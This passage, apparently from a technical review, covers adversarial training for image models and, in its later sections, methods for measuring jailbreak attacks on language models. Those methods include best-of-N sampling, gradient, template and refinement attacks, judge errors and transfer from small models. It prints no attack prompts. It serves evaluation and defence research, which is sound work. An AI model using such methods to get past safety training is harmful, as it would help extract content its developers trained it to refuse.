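| FGSM with random start, DAWNBench techniques | 15 | 25 | 6.3 |

Most of the speed-up came from making PGD training faster, not from switching to the one-step attack. PGD training time fell from 83 hours to under 18 minutes, a factor of 284. Using fewer epochs gave a factor of about 20, and faster epochs gave a factor of about 14. The epochs were faster partly because the original code trains a different network. Switching from PGD to FGSM, the one-step attack, then reduced the time by a further factor of 2.8.

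An epoch with seven PGD steps took eight times as long as a "free" epoch, which matches the rougher estimate of k + 1 for k steps. The program may have computed weight gradients during the attack and thrown them away, an easy mistake to make and worth checking for in any training code.

Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet in 12 hours, using one machine with four of the same cards. Its robust accuracy was 43% at 2/255, or 30% when they trained and tested at 4/255. "Free" training gave 43% and 31% but took 52 hours.

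"Fast is better than free" says that FGSM training with a random start is as effective as PGD training, but the paper's own results don't fully support this. In longer CIFAR-10 runs, FGSM training reached 46.1% robust accuracy in 12 minutes, while PGD training with the same DAWNBench techniques reached 50.7% in 69 minutes. The claim relies on an older published score of 45.8% for PGD training, which came from a different network and a weaker test attack.

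The robustness is real, since an exact verifier certified 96.8% of MNIST digits for a small network trained with FGSM and 96.7% for one trained with PGD. Both certificates use a bound of 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. This is a third of the bound used in training, because verification at the full bound would have taken too long.

Researchers later also tried to reduce the compute used by the multi-step attack itself. Hou and colleagues claim that training with Spiking-PGD matches the usual result with 30% of the original compute.

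### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training can also fail completely. When Wong and colleagues started the attack from the unaltered image, as FGSM originally did, the trained model correctly classified 85.2% of clean images but none of those attacked with PGD. A random start with too large a step, 16/255, also gave zero accuracy under PGD. They used the term catastrophic overfitting for such runs, in which accuracy under PGD collapses within a couple of epochs while accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises.

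They suggested that models collapse because training hardly ever includes pixel changes of intermediate size, so the network can learn to resist only the extremes. A step of ε from the unaltered image changes each pixel by exactly −ε or +ε unless its gradient is zero. When they attacked a collapsed model with PGD, more of the pixel changes were of intermediate size than when they attacked a model that had trained successfully.

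A researcher who tested only with FGSM would report the collapsed model as highly robust. Wong and colleagues checked for collapse by running five PGD steps on one training batch at the end of each epoch, which added less than 1% to the computation. When they stopped training at the first sign of collapse, the two set-ups that had failed reached robust accuracies of 38.9% and 40.4%.

A random start makes a collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented more than 20 fast methods in one program and trained the same ResNet-18 with each for 100 epochs, using three random seeds. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results, with standard deviations across seeds.

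| Training method | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Spread between seeds | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3 | 0.3 | 33 |
| FGSM with random start | 43.1 | 5.3 | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8 | 0.4 | 32 |
| GradAlign | 48.0 | 0.6 | 94 |
| NuAT | 50.1 | 0.2 | 49 |
| PGD | 44.3 | 0.1 | 116 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5 | 0.2 | 117 |

Plain FGSM scores 37% here instead of zero because Pan and Yao kept the version of each model that did best under PGD on 1,000 held-out images, usually the one from just before a collapse. The wide spread in the random-start results suggests that at least one of the three runs went wrong.

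N-FGSM draws its starting noise from a range wider than ε. This raised the score by nearly five points without adding training time and made the results much steadier. GradAlign penalises the network when gradients at neighbouring points differ, and it took three times as long for about the same score. NuAT, which penalises inconsistent predictions around each image, nearly matched the best PGD result in less than half the time. None of the methods in the table needed much more than 2 GB of memory, so they all fit on an old consumer graphics card.

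*SORA* (2026) also lists remedies that adapt the step size during training, including one that sets it separately for each image. But *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) warns that many fast methods can still collapse.

One result in the benchmark shows that ten-step PGD, the usual check, can miss a failure. ELLE, which encourages the loss to change linearly around each image, averaged 50.7% accuracy under PGD with a spread of 3.5 points, but 32.5% under AutoAttack with a spread of 25.3. With only three runs, these figures imply that every model scored at least 45% under PGD and that at least one scored below 18% under AutoAttack. Gradient masking is the likely cause. Someone who trains with few attack steps should therefore run AutoAttack on the final model, even if PGD showed no problem during training.

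Researchers still disagree about what happens inside a network as it collapses. According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), the model almost completely forgets the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern in the training data that a model learns to treat as a signal for a particular answer. Here the FGSM changes would be the pattern, and the model would learn to recognise the attack instead of the object. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes the collapse to drift in the weights.

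These accounts describe features, inputs and weights respectively, so they may be partial descriptions of the same event. This question suits a single machine because a collapse takes only minutes to produce. A useful experiment would change the proposed cause, keep everything else fixed, and test whether the model still collapses. Finding that a quantity changes when a model collapses isn't enough to show that it is the cause, since many things probably change at once.

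### When settings matter more than methods

By 2020, dozens of papers had proposed improvements to adversarial training, but on new benchmarks, ordinary PGD training stopped at the right epoch gave about as much robustness as almost any of the proposed methods. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) looked for the reason in the papers' training settings. Among the 21 CIFAR-10 papers whose settings they list, the number of epochs ranged from 30 to 300 and the batch size from 32 to 256. The papers also used three values of weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each update.

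Pang and colleagues retrained models with different settings and found that weight decay was especially important. With ordinary PGD training, raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased a WideResNet-34-10's robust accuracy by 7.2 points under ten-step PGD and 5.8 points under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy changed by only 0.2 points, so a researcher who tuned the model on clean images would not have noticed the gain.

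The next table uses their AutoAttack results for the same network, in percent, to compare PGD training with TRADES.

| Weight decay | PGD training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 48.72 | 50.94 |
| 0.0005 | 52.19 | 53.83 |

At equal weight decay, TRADES leads by 2.2 or 1.6 points, depending on the value. If PGD training gets the better value and TRADES the worse one, PGD training leads by 1.3 points. With the values swapped, TRADES leads by 5.1. Published work has also used different values. The original TRADES code used 0.0002, and Rice and colleagues used 0.0005 in the 2020 study that made ordinary PGD training look strong.

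Other routine choices had effects of similar size. Replacing the usual optimiser, stochastic gradient descent, with Adam lowered a ResNet-18's AutoAttack accuracy from 48.5% to 44.0%. A weak test can miss the robustness lost through a training shortcut. Shortening the training attack on images that the model already got wrong raised clean accuracy and hardly changed accuracy under ten-step PGD, but lowered AutoAttack accuracy by about two points.

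A graphics card with little memory can force a smaller batch size, which changes training because the weights update more often and on noisier gradients. Splitting a batch doesn't affect an attack on a finished model. Cutting the batch size from 128 to 64 lowered the ResNet-18's robust accuracy under PGD by 2.3 points, and halving the learning rate recovered about half of that drop.

Pan and Yao avoid most of these problems by giving every method the same network and settings. Even so, their claim that fast methods can match or surpass PGD training depends on which of their PGD results is used. They say they applied weight averaging, in which the final model uses a running average of the weights from the whole of training, to every method, yet they list PGD training both with and without it. Averaging made a bigger difference than most of the methods in the benchmark. On CIFAR-10, NuAT beats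 PGD training without averaging by 5.8 points but trails PGD training with averaging by 0.4.

Identical settings can also be unfair, because different methods may need different values. Pang and colleagues found that networks with certain activation functions (the non-linear operations between layers) did much worse at a weight decay of 0.0005 than at 0.00005, so a comparison at 0.0005 would have made those functions look worse than they are. It is usually fairer to give each method the same number of tuning runs and choose its settings on held-out images under attack.

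A single GPU can tune both a new method and its baseline on CIFAR-10. Testing five values of weight decay and three learning rates, with three seeds for each combination, takes 45 runs per method. At the speeds Wong and colleagues reported on an RTX 2080 Ti, those runs take about five hours for FGSM training and 13 for PGD training. A researcher who tunes only the new method and copies the baseline's score from an older paper saves time but can't tell whether the gain came from the method or the tuning.

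### Scaling laws for robust image models

Fair tuning makes a comparison valid for the network tested. Bartoldson and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory carried out 238 training runs to find out how robustness changes with network size. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images from generators of different quality.

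They then fitted a formula for the loss, which in their case combines performance on clean and attacked test images. For a model with N weights trained on D images of perfect quality, it is

$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}}+0.48$$

The first term shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. Halving the first requires a model 18 times as large, and halving the second requires 20 times as many images. Doing both multiplies the compute by about 370.

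The last term does not shrink as the model and dataset grow. Bartoldson and colleagues convert loss to robust accuracy with a straight-line fit, 1.2575 − 0.7496L, so a loss of 0.48 gives a ceiling of about 90%. Images from their best generator raise the last term to about 0.56, which lowers the ceiling to 84%.

The formula also helps to divide compute between model size and data. Bartoldson and colleagues compared their models with a 2023 model by Wang and colleagues, which had 267 million weights and scored 70.7%, slightly below the record of 71.1%. According to the formula, that model was too large for the number of images it was trained on. With the same training compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a model with 79 million weights on more images and reached 71.6%. Their best model, with 366 million weights, scored 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. It is one of the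 two RobustBench leaders on which AutoAttack took more than 100 hours.

Only the lower part of this range is practical on one machine. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate training compute as 7,822 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. At the theoretical peak of an RTX 5090 in 32-bit arithmetic, their smallest run would take about 40 minutes and the largest run in their fit would take nearly four weeks. The 73.71% model would take more than five months. A model with 53 million weights trained on 10 million images would take 11 hours, so a careful study could cover several sizes below that.

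### How far a fit can reach

Testing a fitted curve requires more data points than the curve has unknowns. A curve relating one method's results to model size has three unknowns (a scale, an exponent and a floor), so it can usually pass exactly through the results for three sizes even if the formula is wrong. A fourth size begins to test the formula. The best test is to predict the result for a model larger than any used in the fit, and to write down the prediction before training that model.

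Bartoldson and colleagues tested their formula on two held-out sets of images, but not on a held-out larger model. Their best model allows a rough check after the fact, because it was 16% larger than any in the fit and saw five times as many images. For this model, the formula predicts a robust accuracy of 73.6% under the PGD attack used for the fit. That attack gives scores about one point higher than AutoAttack, so the prediction for AutoAttack is roughly 72.6%, compared with the measured 73.7%. The formula therefore works fairly well slightly beyond the range of its data.

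Extrapolation is much less certain at larger scales. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted three different formulas and used each to predict the loss at 10^25 operations, about 40,000 times their largest fitted run. For one of their image generators, the predictions correspond to robust accuracies of 88%, 80% and 79%. The formula that gives the highest figure is a power law with no lower limit on loss, so it cannot predict a ceiling on accuracy. Their estimate that human-level robustness would take about 10^30 operations extrapolates by another factor of 100,000.

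Separate evidence for a ceiling comes from the 2,629 altered images that fooled the best model. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified these images, and by the team's criteria, 727 no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Assuming people would correctly classify every image that the model did, average human accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted limit. This supports Fort's objection that standard attacks sometimes change what a person sees. However, the participants knew that the images were altered, and three colleagues are a small sample.

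Models with fewer than 100 million weights did worse than the formula above predicted when trained on more than 10 million good images, so Bartoldson and colleagues left such runs out of the fit. Including them barely changed the formula's constants. But a single-machine study would work in this range, and trends there may differ from those among larger models.

### How a ranking can reverse

Two methods can change places as models grow if one has a better start and the other a lower floor. Suppose that, for models with N million weights, the percentage of images an attacker can break is

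$$P=30+\frac{40}{N^{1/4}},\qquad Q=40+\frac{20}{N^{1/4}}$$

At one million weights, method Q is better, with 60% broken compared with 70% for P. At 16 million, both are at 50%, and at 256 million, P is better, with 40% compared with 45% for Q. A study of models with up to ten million weights would favour Q however many seeds it used, though it might show Q's lead shrinking from ten points to about one.

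A gain measured on a small model may not carry over to larger ones. Pang and colleagues found a possible example when they replaced the usual ReLU activation with a smooth version, Softplus. Robust accuracy under PGD rose by 0.7 points on a ResNet-18, but changed by −0.2 and +0.3 points on two larger WideResNets. They concluded that small networks benefit more from smooth activations. The differences are small enough to be noise, but the ResNet-18 result alone would have suggested a general improvement.

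The apparent effect of model size can also depend on how a study measures robustness. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that average attack success falls by 13.4 percentage points for every tenfold increase in weights. The average covers random changes, masks and image corruptions, none of which uses gradients to search for a worst case. The trend is therefore weak evidence about robustness to PGD. It also can't continue past about 35 billion weights, where the fitted line reaches zero.

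*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures how much adversarial training it takes to bring attack success on a text classifier down to 10%. The classifiers come from Pythia, a family of open language models of different sizes. The results depended heavily on the attack used in training. With one attack, the compute needed grew roughly as N^0.6, where N is model size (the 95% interval for the exponent is 0.42 to 0.78). Pretraining compute grows faster, so the defence took about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest. With a weaker training attack, no model of any size reached the target, so a researcher who had tried only that attack might have concluded that larger models don't help.

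### What a small training study can support

A small study can refute a general claim even if its results don't hold for larger networks. Wong and colleagues needed only one well-tested exception to disprove the widespread belief that one-step training could not produce a robust model. Their failed runs also showed that a model can have high accuracy under FGSM without being robust.

A small training experiment can also demonstrate a mechanism in the setting tested. When Wong and colleagues changed only the attack's starting point, making it random, robust accuracy rose from zero to 44%. This is good evidence that the original starting point caused the collapse in a ResNet-18 trained for 30 epochs. It doesn't show that a random start prevents collapse in other networks or longer training, and the uneven results in Pan and Yao's 100-epoch runs suggest that it sometimes doesn't.

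In *Massively Parallel Evasion Attacks and the Pitfalls of Adversarial Retraining*, Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth (2024) draw broader conclusions than their evidence supports. They trained support vector machines, a fast and fairly simple type of classifier, on artificial two-class data that a straight boundary could separate. Retraining with attacked samples added to the data took much more time and did not reliably prevent confident errors. They conclude that such retraining is unlikely to be an effective defence and say that their analysis generalises to more elaborate models.

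They chose simple models to test many more settings with the same compute, which is a sensible use of limited hardware. But their experiments cannot show how neural networks behave, and adversarial training gives the CIFAR-10 networks described above robust accuracies of 50% or more. Their attack could also move every feature by a full standard deviation. If the two classes are closer together than that, no training method could make a classifier robust. The experiments do show that retraining can fail even on data that is easy to classify without an attacker.

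A ranking of training methods holds only for the range of models, data and settings tested. A single GPU can establish that method A beat method B on ResNet-18, with equal tuning, at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and that result is useful. Testing a second and third network size is more informative about larger models than repeating runs on the first, because it shows whether the gap between the methods grows or shrinks with size.

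## Language-model attacks under a fixed compute budget

Most attacks on chat models are jailbreaks, which try to get the model to answer a harmful request that its developer trained it to refuse. As with images, a successful attack is stronger evidence than a failed one, but both success and failure are harder to establish with text.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 100,000 entries. An attacker has to replace one token with another, and can't change it by a tiny amount as with a pixel. The attack program uses the gradient to pick replacements that might help, and must then run forward passes to check them. With a vocabulary of that size, an attacker who may choose 20 tokens freely has about 10^100 combinations to search. Text also has no natural perturbation bound, so the threat model usually limits the number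 of tries or the amount of computation instead.

A language model's answers to the same request can vary because it normally draws each token at random from the probabilities it has computed. It may refuse nine times and answer on the tenth. Someone who wants dangerous instructions may need only one answer, so researchers often count an attack as successful if any of N tries works. For an image classifier that adds random noise, a single error is weak evidence because it may be due to chance.

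Nobody can list the correct outputs in advance, so another language model, called the judge, is usually used to classify each of the target model's answers as harmful or not. The judge also needs memory, and a consumer graphics card often has room only for a small target model or a quantised one, which stores each weight in fewer bits.

### Errors by the judge

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares automated judges with the majority votes of human labellers on 596 responses from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. A classifier trained for the task had a precision of 0.835, meaning that people agreed with 83.5% of its "harmful" verdicts. Its recall was 0.974, meaning that it caught 97.4% of the responses that people labelled harmful. Three general chat models acting as judges had a precision of 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65.

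The measured attack success rate equals the true rate multiplied by the judge's recall and divided by its precision. If 40% of the responses were harmful, the classifier would give a rate of 47%. A chat model used as a judge with a recall of 0.65 would give about 30%, and one with a recall of 0.06 would give about 3%, which would lead a researcher to conclude that the attacked model was nearly safe.

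*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* recommends that researchers label a sample by hand, report the judge's precision and recall on it, and correct the success rate for precision. Correcting for precision alone removes the false alarms but does not restore the missed successes. Precision also depends on how many harmful responses there are to find, so a figure from one model may not fit another. It is safer to use the false-positive rate f, which is the share of harmless responses that the judge flags. With recall r and a measured rate A, the true rate is

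$$T=\frac{A-f}{r-f}$$

If half of the 596 responses were harmful, the classifier's precision and recall would imply a false-positive rate of about 19%. At that rate, if a well-defended model gave harmful answers 5% of the time, the classifier would count 23% of its answers as successful attacks, and about four in five of those would be false positives. Judge error can therefore make a defence look weaker or stronger than it is.

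The hand-labelled sample should come from the study's own responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites evidence that judges tend to be overconfident and that their calibration worsens on jailbreak attacks and on answers from different models. Some models also produce harmful-sounding but deceptive answers that fool the judge. According to *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), a judge's resistance to manipulation depends heavily on the judge model and the wording of its instructions, so a published success rate means little unless the study reports both. A person can label 200 responses in a few hours without a graphics card.

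### A larger search against the same defence

Attacks on language models that only give scores don't need a judge. A retriever, for example, scores passages by their relevance to a search query. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, edited irrelevant passages and counted an attack as successful when the edited passage ranked first. A program can check the ranking, so their results show the effect of search size without judge error.

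The experiment compared an ordinary retriever with one adversarially trained, at high strength, against small changes to letters and words. The attack used the same kind of change. It kept several promising versions of the passage (beams), tried several edits of each (variants) and repeated this for a set number of steps.

| Retriever | Success with 8 beams, 8 variants, 128 steps (%) | Success with 16 beams, 16 variants, 512 steps (%) |
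|---|---|---|
| Without adversarial training | 72.16 | 99.66 |
| With adversarial training | 9.28 | 78.01 |

The smaller search tests up to 8,192 candidates per passage, and the larger one tests up to 131,072, or 16 times as many. Adversarial training prevents 87% of the successful attacks when measured with the smaller search, but 22% when measured with the larger one. The percentages are consistent with 291 attacked passages, of which the smaller search broke 27 on the trained model and the larger one broke 227.

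The training mainly made the attack take longer. With each failure counted as 512 steps, the larger search averaged 63 steps on the ordinary retriever and 263 on the trained one. Its successful attacks on the trained retriever must therefore have averaged about 190 steps, more than the smaller search allowed. Gradient-guided token swaps would have exposed the weakness sooner, since they broke both retrievers on every passage, averaging 16 steps on the ordinary one and 24 on the trained one.

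A researcher with one card can save about as much time by attacking fewer passages as by searching fewer candidates. The slowest test that Tamber and colleagues ran, a gradient-guided attack on a model with 3 billion weights, took about 24 hours on an H100. A search with a sixteenth of the candidates would take about 90 minutes, which is why someone with one card might choose it. The larger search would take about as long on a sixteenth of the passages. With 18 passages instead of 291, it would probably break about 14, which is enough to show that 9% is far too low.

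### Repeated tries

The simplest way to use more compute when attacking a chat model is to repeat the attempt. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines ASR@N as the share of harmful requests on which at least one of N independent tries succeeds. If every request had the same chance θ of success on each try, this share would be 1−(1−θ)^N, the same formula as for restarts.

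Requests differ in difficulty, though. Feng and colleagues assume that θ varies across requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean, α/(α+β), is the success rate on a single try. Averaging the chance of N failures, (1−θ)^N, over this distribution gives

$$\mathrm{ASR@}N=1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}\;\approx\;1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

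where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The approximation on the right holds for large N.

Suppose that 5% of single tries succeed. The table compares a set of equally hard requests with a set in which each request's chance of success per try is drawn from a Beta(0.5, 9.5) distribution, which also has a mean of 5%.

| Tries per request | Requests broken if all are equally hard (%) | Requests broken under Beta(0.5, 9.5) (%) |
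|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 40.1 | 30.7 |
| 100 | 99.4 | 70.9 |
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 90.4 |

Under the beta distribution, a third of the requests have a success chance below 1% per try. Attacks succeed early on the easy requests and leave the hard ones, so the overall success rate rises more slowly with further tries. A researcher who measured 5% on single tries and assumed all requests were equally difficult would badly overestimate the risk at 100 tries, but reporting only the 5% would understate it even more.

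Feng and colleagues also propose a measure called Budget@τ, the number of tries needed to break a share τ of the requests. In the example, Budget@90% is 45 if all requests are equally hard and about 920 under the beta distribution. The parameter α controls how fast the unbroken share shrinks. If α is 0.5, a hundred times as many tries leave a tenth as many requests unbroken. If α is 0.16, they leave nearly half as many. (Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small α makes risk grow quickly, but their formula implies the opposite.)

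Comparing attacks on a single try can rank them in the wrong order. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, an attacker model called ADV-LLM had a higher success rate on one try than random changes to the spelling of the request. The random changes had overtaken it by 15 tries, and after 1,000 tries they had succeeded on 92.6% of the requests, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM.

### Predicting a thousand tries from a hundred

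The version of HarmBench's standard set that Feng and colleagues used has 159 requests. At 300 tokens per answer and an assumed speed of 1,000 tokens a second, 100 tries per request take about 80 minutes on one card and 1,000 tries take about 13 hours, excluding the judge's running time. The beta model may make the longer run unnecessary.

The procedure counts the successes in n tries on each request and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. It then starts from the measured ASR@n and extrapolates:

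$$\mathrm{ASR@}N\approx1-\big(1-\mathrm{ASR@}n\big)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

In the example, extrapolating from 70.9% at 100 tries with an α of 0.5 gives 90.8% at 1,000, close to the exact 90.4%. Applying the equal-difficulty formula to each request with its own observed success rate would be simpler, but any request that failed on all 100 tries would get a rate of zero, so in the example this method could never predict more than 70.9%.

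Feng and colleagues tested the procedure on 12 combinations of three attacks, two models and two judges. They ran 10,000 tries per request to measure the real ASR@1000, then predicted it from 100 of those tries. The predictions missed by 1.66 percentage points on average and 6 at most, compared with an average of 12.04 for the simpler method. Their introduction gives the average as 1.25, but the 12 errors they list average 1.66. Nine of the 12 predictions were too low and two were too high, so the errors tend to make a model look safer than it is. Half of the measured rates were above 97%, so predictions for those could not be more than 3 points too high.

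Predictions of Budget@95% from 200 tries were less precise. They gave 466, 382 and 197 tries for three combinations that actually needed 484, 320 and 223. How the tries were divided hardly mattered. With about 8,000 tries in total, the mean error was 2.15 points for 50 tries on each of 159 requests and 2.27 points for 200 tries on each of 40 requests.

The method depends on the beta distribution being roughly right. The distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations, was marginal in one and failed in two. Feng and colleagues attribute the poor fits to borderline test results or to too many requests that almost always failed or almost always succeeded. Some requests may also be unbreakable, for instance because a filter blocks them every time. If a tenth of requests are unbreakable, ASR@N levels off at 90%, but under the beta model it eventually reaches 100%.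 A hundred failures in a row don't show that a request is unbreakable, since they are also compatible with a success chance as high as 3%. There is some evidence for extrapolating from 100 tries to 1,000, but none for extrapolating to a million.

The formula also treats the tries as independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal could need fewer.

Repeated sampling also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, 100 tries per request will produce at least one false success on about 63% of requests, even if the model never gives a harmful answer. In Feng and colleagues' data, 1,000 tries with random text changes broke 97.6% of the requests on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, according to one judge and 88.0% according to the other. A person should at least read the first reported success on each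 request, which is at most 159 answers.

### Counting operations instead of tries

The computation needed for one attempt can vary widely between attacks. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the attacker's effort in floating-point operations. It counts about 2NL operations for a forward pass through a model with N weights on L tokens, and twice as many for a backward pass.

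They compared three types of attack. A template attack (JailBroken) places the request in a ready-made frame, and a refinement attack (PAIR) has a second language model rewrite the request after each refusal. A gradient attack (GCG) uses the target's weights to search for extra text to add. The operations per step are

$$C_{\text{template}}=2N_ML_{\text{answer}}+2N_JL_J$$
$$C_{\text{refinement}}=C_{\text{template}}+2N_AL_A$$
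$$C_{\text{gradient}}=C_{\text{template}}+131\times2N_ML_{\text{prompt}}$$

where M is the target model, J the judge and A the model that rewrites requests. The 131 consists of 128 candidate texts, each needing a forward pass, and one gradient, which Ehghaghi and colleagues count as three passes. On a target with 8 billion weights, a 250-token answer takes 4 trillion operations. A gradient search over a 100-token prompt takes 210 trillion per step.

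The count does not depend on the graphics card, so someone with an old card can compare results with a laboratory's. The count is only a rough guide to running time, because memory speed and parallel processing also affect it.

Ehghaghi and colleagues studied ten open models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Tulu 3 families. They allowed each attack ten steps on each of 200 HarmBench requests and repeated every run with ten random seeds. Each run used a single 48 GB data-centre card. One seed took up to an hour for the template and refinement attacks and 3 to 10 hours for the gradient attack. The table shows the percentage of requests on which each attack succeeded within ten steps.

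| Model | Gradient | Refinement | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 81 | 97 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 73 | 97 | 94 |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion, after supervised fine-tuning | 31 | 42 | 50 |
| Tulu 3, after preference training | 52 | 75 | 67 |
| Tulu 3, final version | 54 | 79 | 90 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 36 | 98 | 86 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, with extra safety training | 67 | 75 | 83 |

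Before any of this training, Tulu 3 complied with every request under every attack. The tenth model, a larger Qwen3, appears only in a transfer test. Model rankings were nearly the same on a second benchmark.

A low score against one type of attack is weak evidence of resistance to others. Extra safety training made the 4-billion Qwen3 model more resistant to refinement but nearly doubled the success of the gradient attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this happened because the training used natural-language attacks, whereas the gradient attack produces unnatural text. Results also depend on the mix of requests. On the safety-trained model, the compute needed to break half the requests with templates varied about fivefold between categories of harm.

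Ten steps are very few for a gradient search and test at most 1,280 candidates per request, fewer than the smaller of the two searches on the retriever. The gradient attack never broke half the requests on the fine-tuned Tulu 3 or the ordinary 4-billion Qwen3, but that may only be because it stopped too early. At the reported speed, 500 steps would take between six days and three weeks per seed.

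The judge, a quantised 8-billion-parameter model, is also a weak point, and Ehghaghi and colleagues list its errors among the study's limits. In one of their printed examples of a success, the refinement attack had drifted to a question about sharing open-source software, and the judge flagged the harmless answer as harmful.

### Does a larger model resist better?

The gradient attack needed 20 times as many operations to succeed on half the requests against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as against the 0.5-billion-parameter one. The template attack needed 2.8 times as many. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects a model against attacks that need a lot of compute but does little against those that need less.

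The success rates in the table support this better than the operation counts do. A pass through the larger model takes 14 times as many operations as a pass through the smaller one, so attacking it would take more operations even if both attacks succeeded after the same number of steps. The judge takes the same number of operations whichever model is under attack, which narrows the gap for the template attack. The counts also don't fit the stated settings. With inputs of at least 1,800 tokens, one call to the judge would take 29 trillion operations, yet the whole template attack on the smallest model supposedly took 8.2 trillion. Either the inputs were shorter or the program miscounted the operations.

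Among models that score text, robustness shows no steady trend with size. Tamber and colleagues attacked three published reward models, which score chatbot answers for use in training. Spelling and word changes succeeded on 86% of attempts against the model with 1 billion weights, 57% against the one with 3 billion and 84% against the one with 8 billion. Results from only the two smaller models would have suggested that robustness improves with size. They tested only one model of each size, so the lower rate at 3 billion may reflect that model's training run.

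Ehghaghi and colleagues cite similar findings from a 2025 scaling study by Howe and colleagues. In that study, larger models were not consistently more robust, but more attack compute raised success rates substantially and predictably. A single-machine study can therefore plot attack success against compute on one model and extrapolate slightly beyond the measured range with some confidence. Extrapolating across model sizes is riskier because training often changes with size.

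None of the three attacks in *Risk Under Pressure* was designed against a particular defence, and adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence being tested, can change the result completely. Ehghaghi and colleagues note that Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 recent defences with adaptive attacks in 2025. Success rates were generally above 90%, although the original evaluations had reported rates near zero. Those evaluations had often used fixed sets of attack prompts or weak searches, and more tries with the same prompts would not necessarily have revealed the problem. Automated attackers from 2026, such as AutoDojo and Claudini, make adaptive testing possible for researchers who can't design every attack by hand.

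### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

A white-box attack on a large model may not fit on a consumer GPU, but the researcher can run it on a small model and send the resulting text to the large one. Ehghaghi and colleagues tried this with the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as the source and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 as the target. (They list Tulu 3 as the source in their set-up but Qwen2.5 in their results.) The attack succeeded on 99% of requests to the small model and 15% of requests to the large one. Success on the large model rose over the first few steps and then levelled off, so running more steps on the small model would probably have gained little.

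The 15% is hard to interpret because the results table leaves out two comparisons. It does not show how often a direct gradient attack would have broken the larger model, so 15% could be a small or a large part of what was possible. It also gives no success rate for the unaltered requests, and ten sampled answers to those might have produced some of the same successes.

Transfer to a deployed model can be much stronger. ADV-LLM, the attacker model in Feng and colleagues' study, learned its attacks on Llama-3-8B. After 1,000 tries, it succeeded on nearly every request against the related Llama-3.1-8B and on 72% to 75% against GPT-4.1-mini, depending on the judge. Random spelling changes, which need no source model, did better against GPT-4.1-mini.

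A success on the larger model is valid evidence about that model wherever the attack came from, provided the judge was right. A failed transfer is weak evidence of robustness, because an attack aimed directly at the larger model might have worked.

A small model's robustness is an even weaker guide to a larger one's. In the table above, the template attack's success rate differs by only five points between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, but by 40 points between versions of Tulu 3 with the same number of weights. A small model with different safety training may therefore be a worse stand-in for a larger model than one that differs only in size.

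Which of two models looks safer can also change as the number of tries grows. Feng and colleagues' fitted values put the success rate of a single try with random spelling changes at about 5% on the open model Llama-3.1-8B and 15% on GPT-4.1-mini, as judged by the HarmBench classifier. After 1,000 tries, the same classifier counted 97.6% of the requests as broken on Llama and 92.6% on GPT-4.1-mini.

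Many home users can attack only a quantised copy of an 8-billion-parameter model, because the 16-bit original would fill a 16 GB card. Rounding the weights changes the model's output probabilities, which could change whether it refuses a borderline request. Neither Ehghaghi and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues report attacks on the same model with and without quantisation, so their results can't show how large the effect is.

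A researcher can measure part of the difference between the quantised copy and the 16-bit original by sending the original the attack texts found on the copy. This requires only the model's answers, not gradients, so it can run with part of the model in the computer's main memory. At a minute per answer, 200 texts take a little over three hours. If nearly all of them still work, the quantised copy was good enough for finding attacks. This test doesn't cover requests for which the attack failed on the quantised copy, because there is no successful text to send. For those, the researcher has to run the attack on the original, at least for a small sample.

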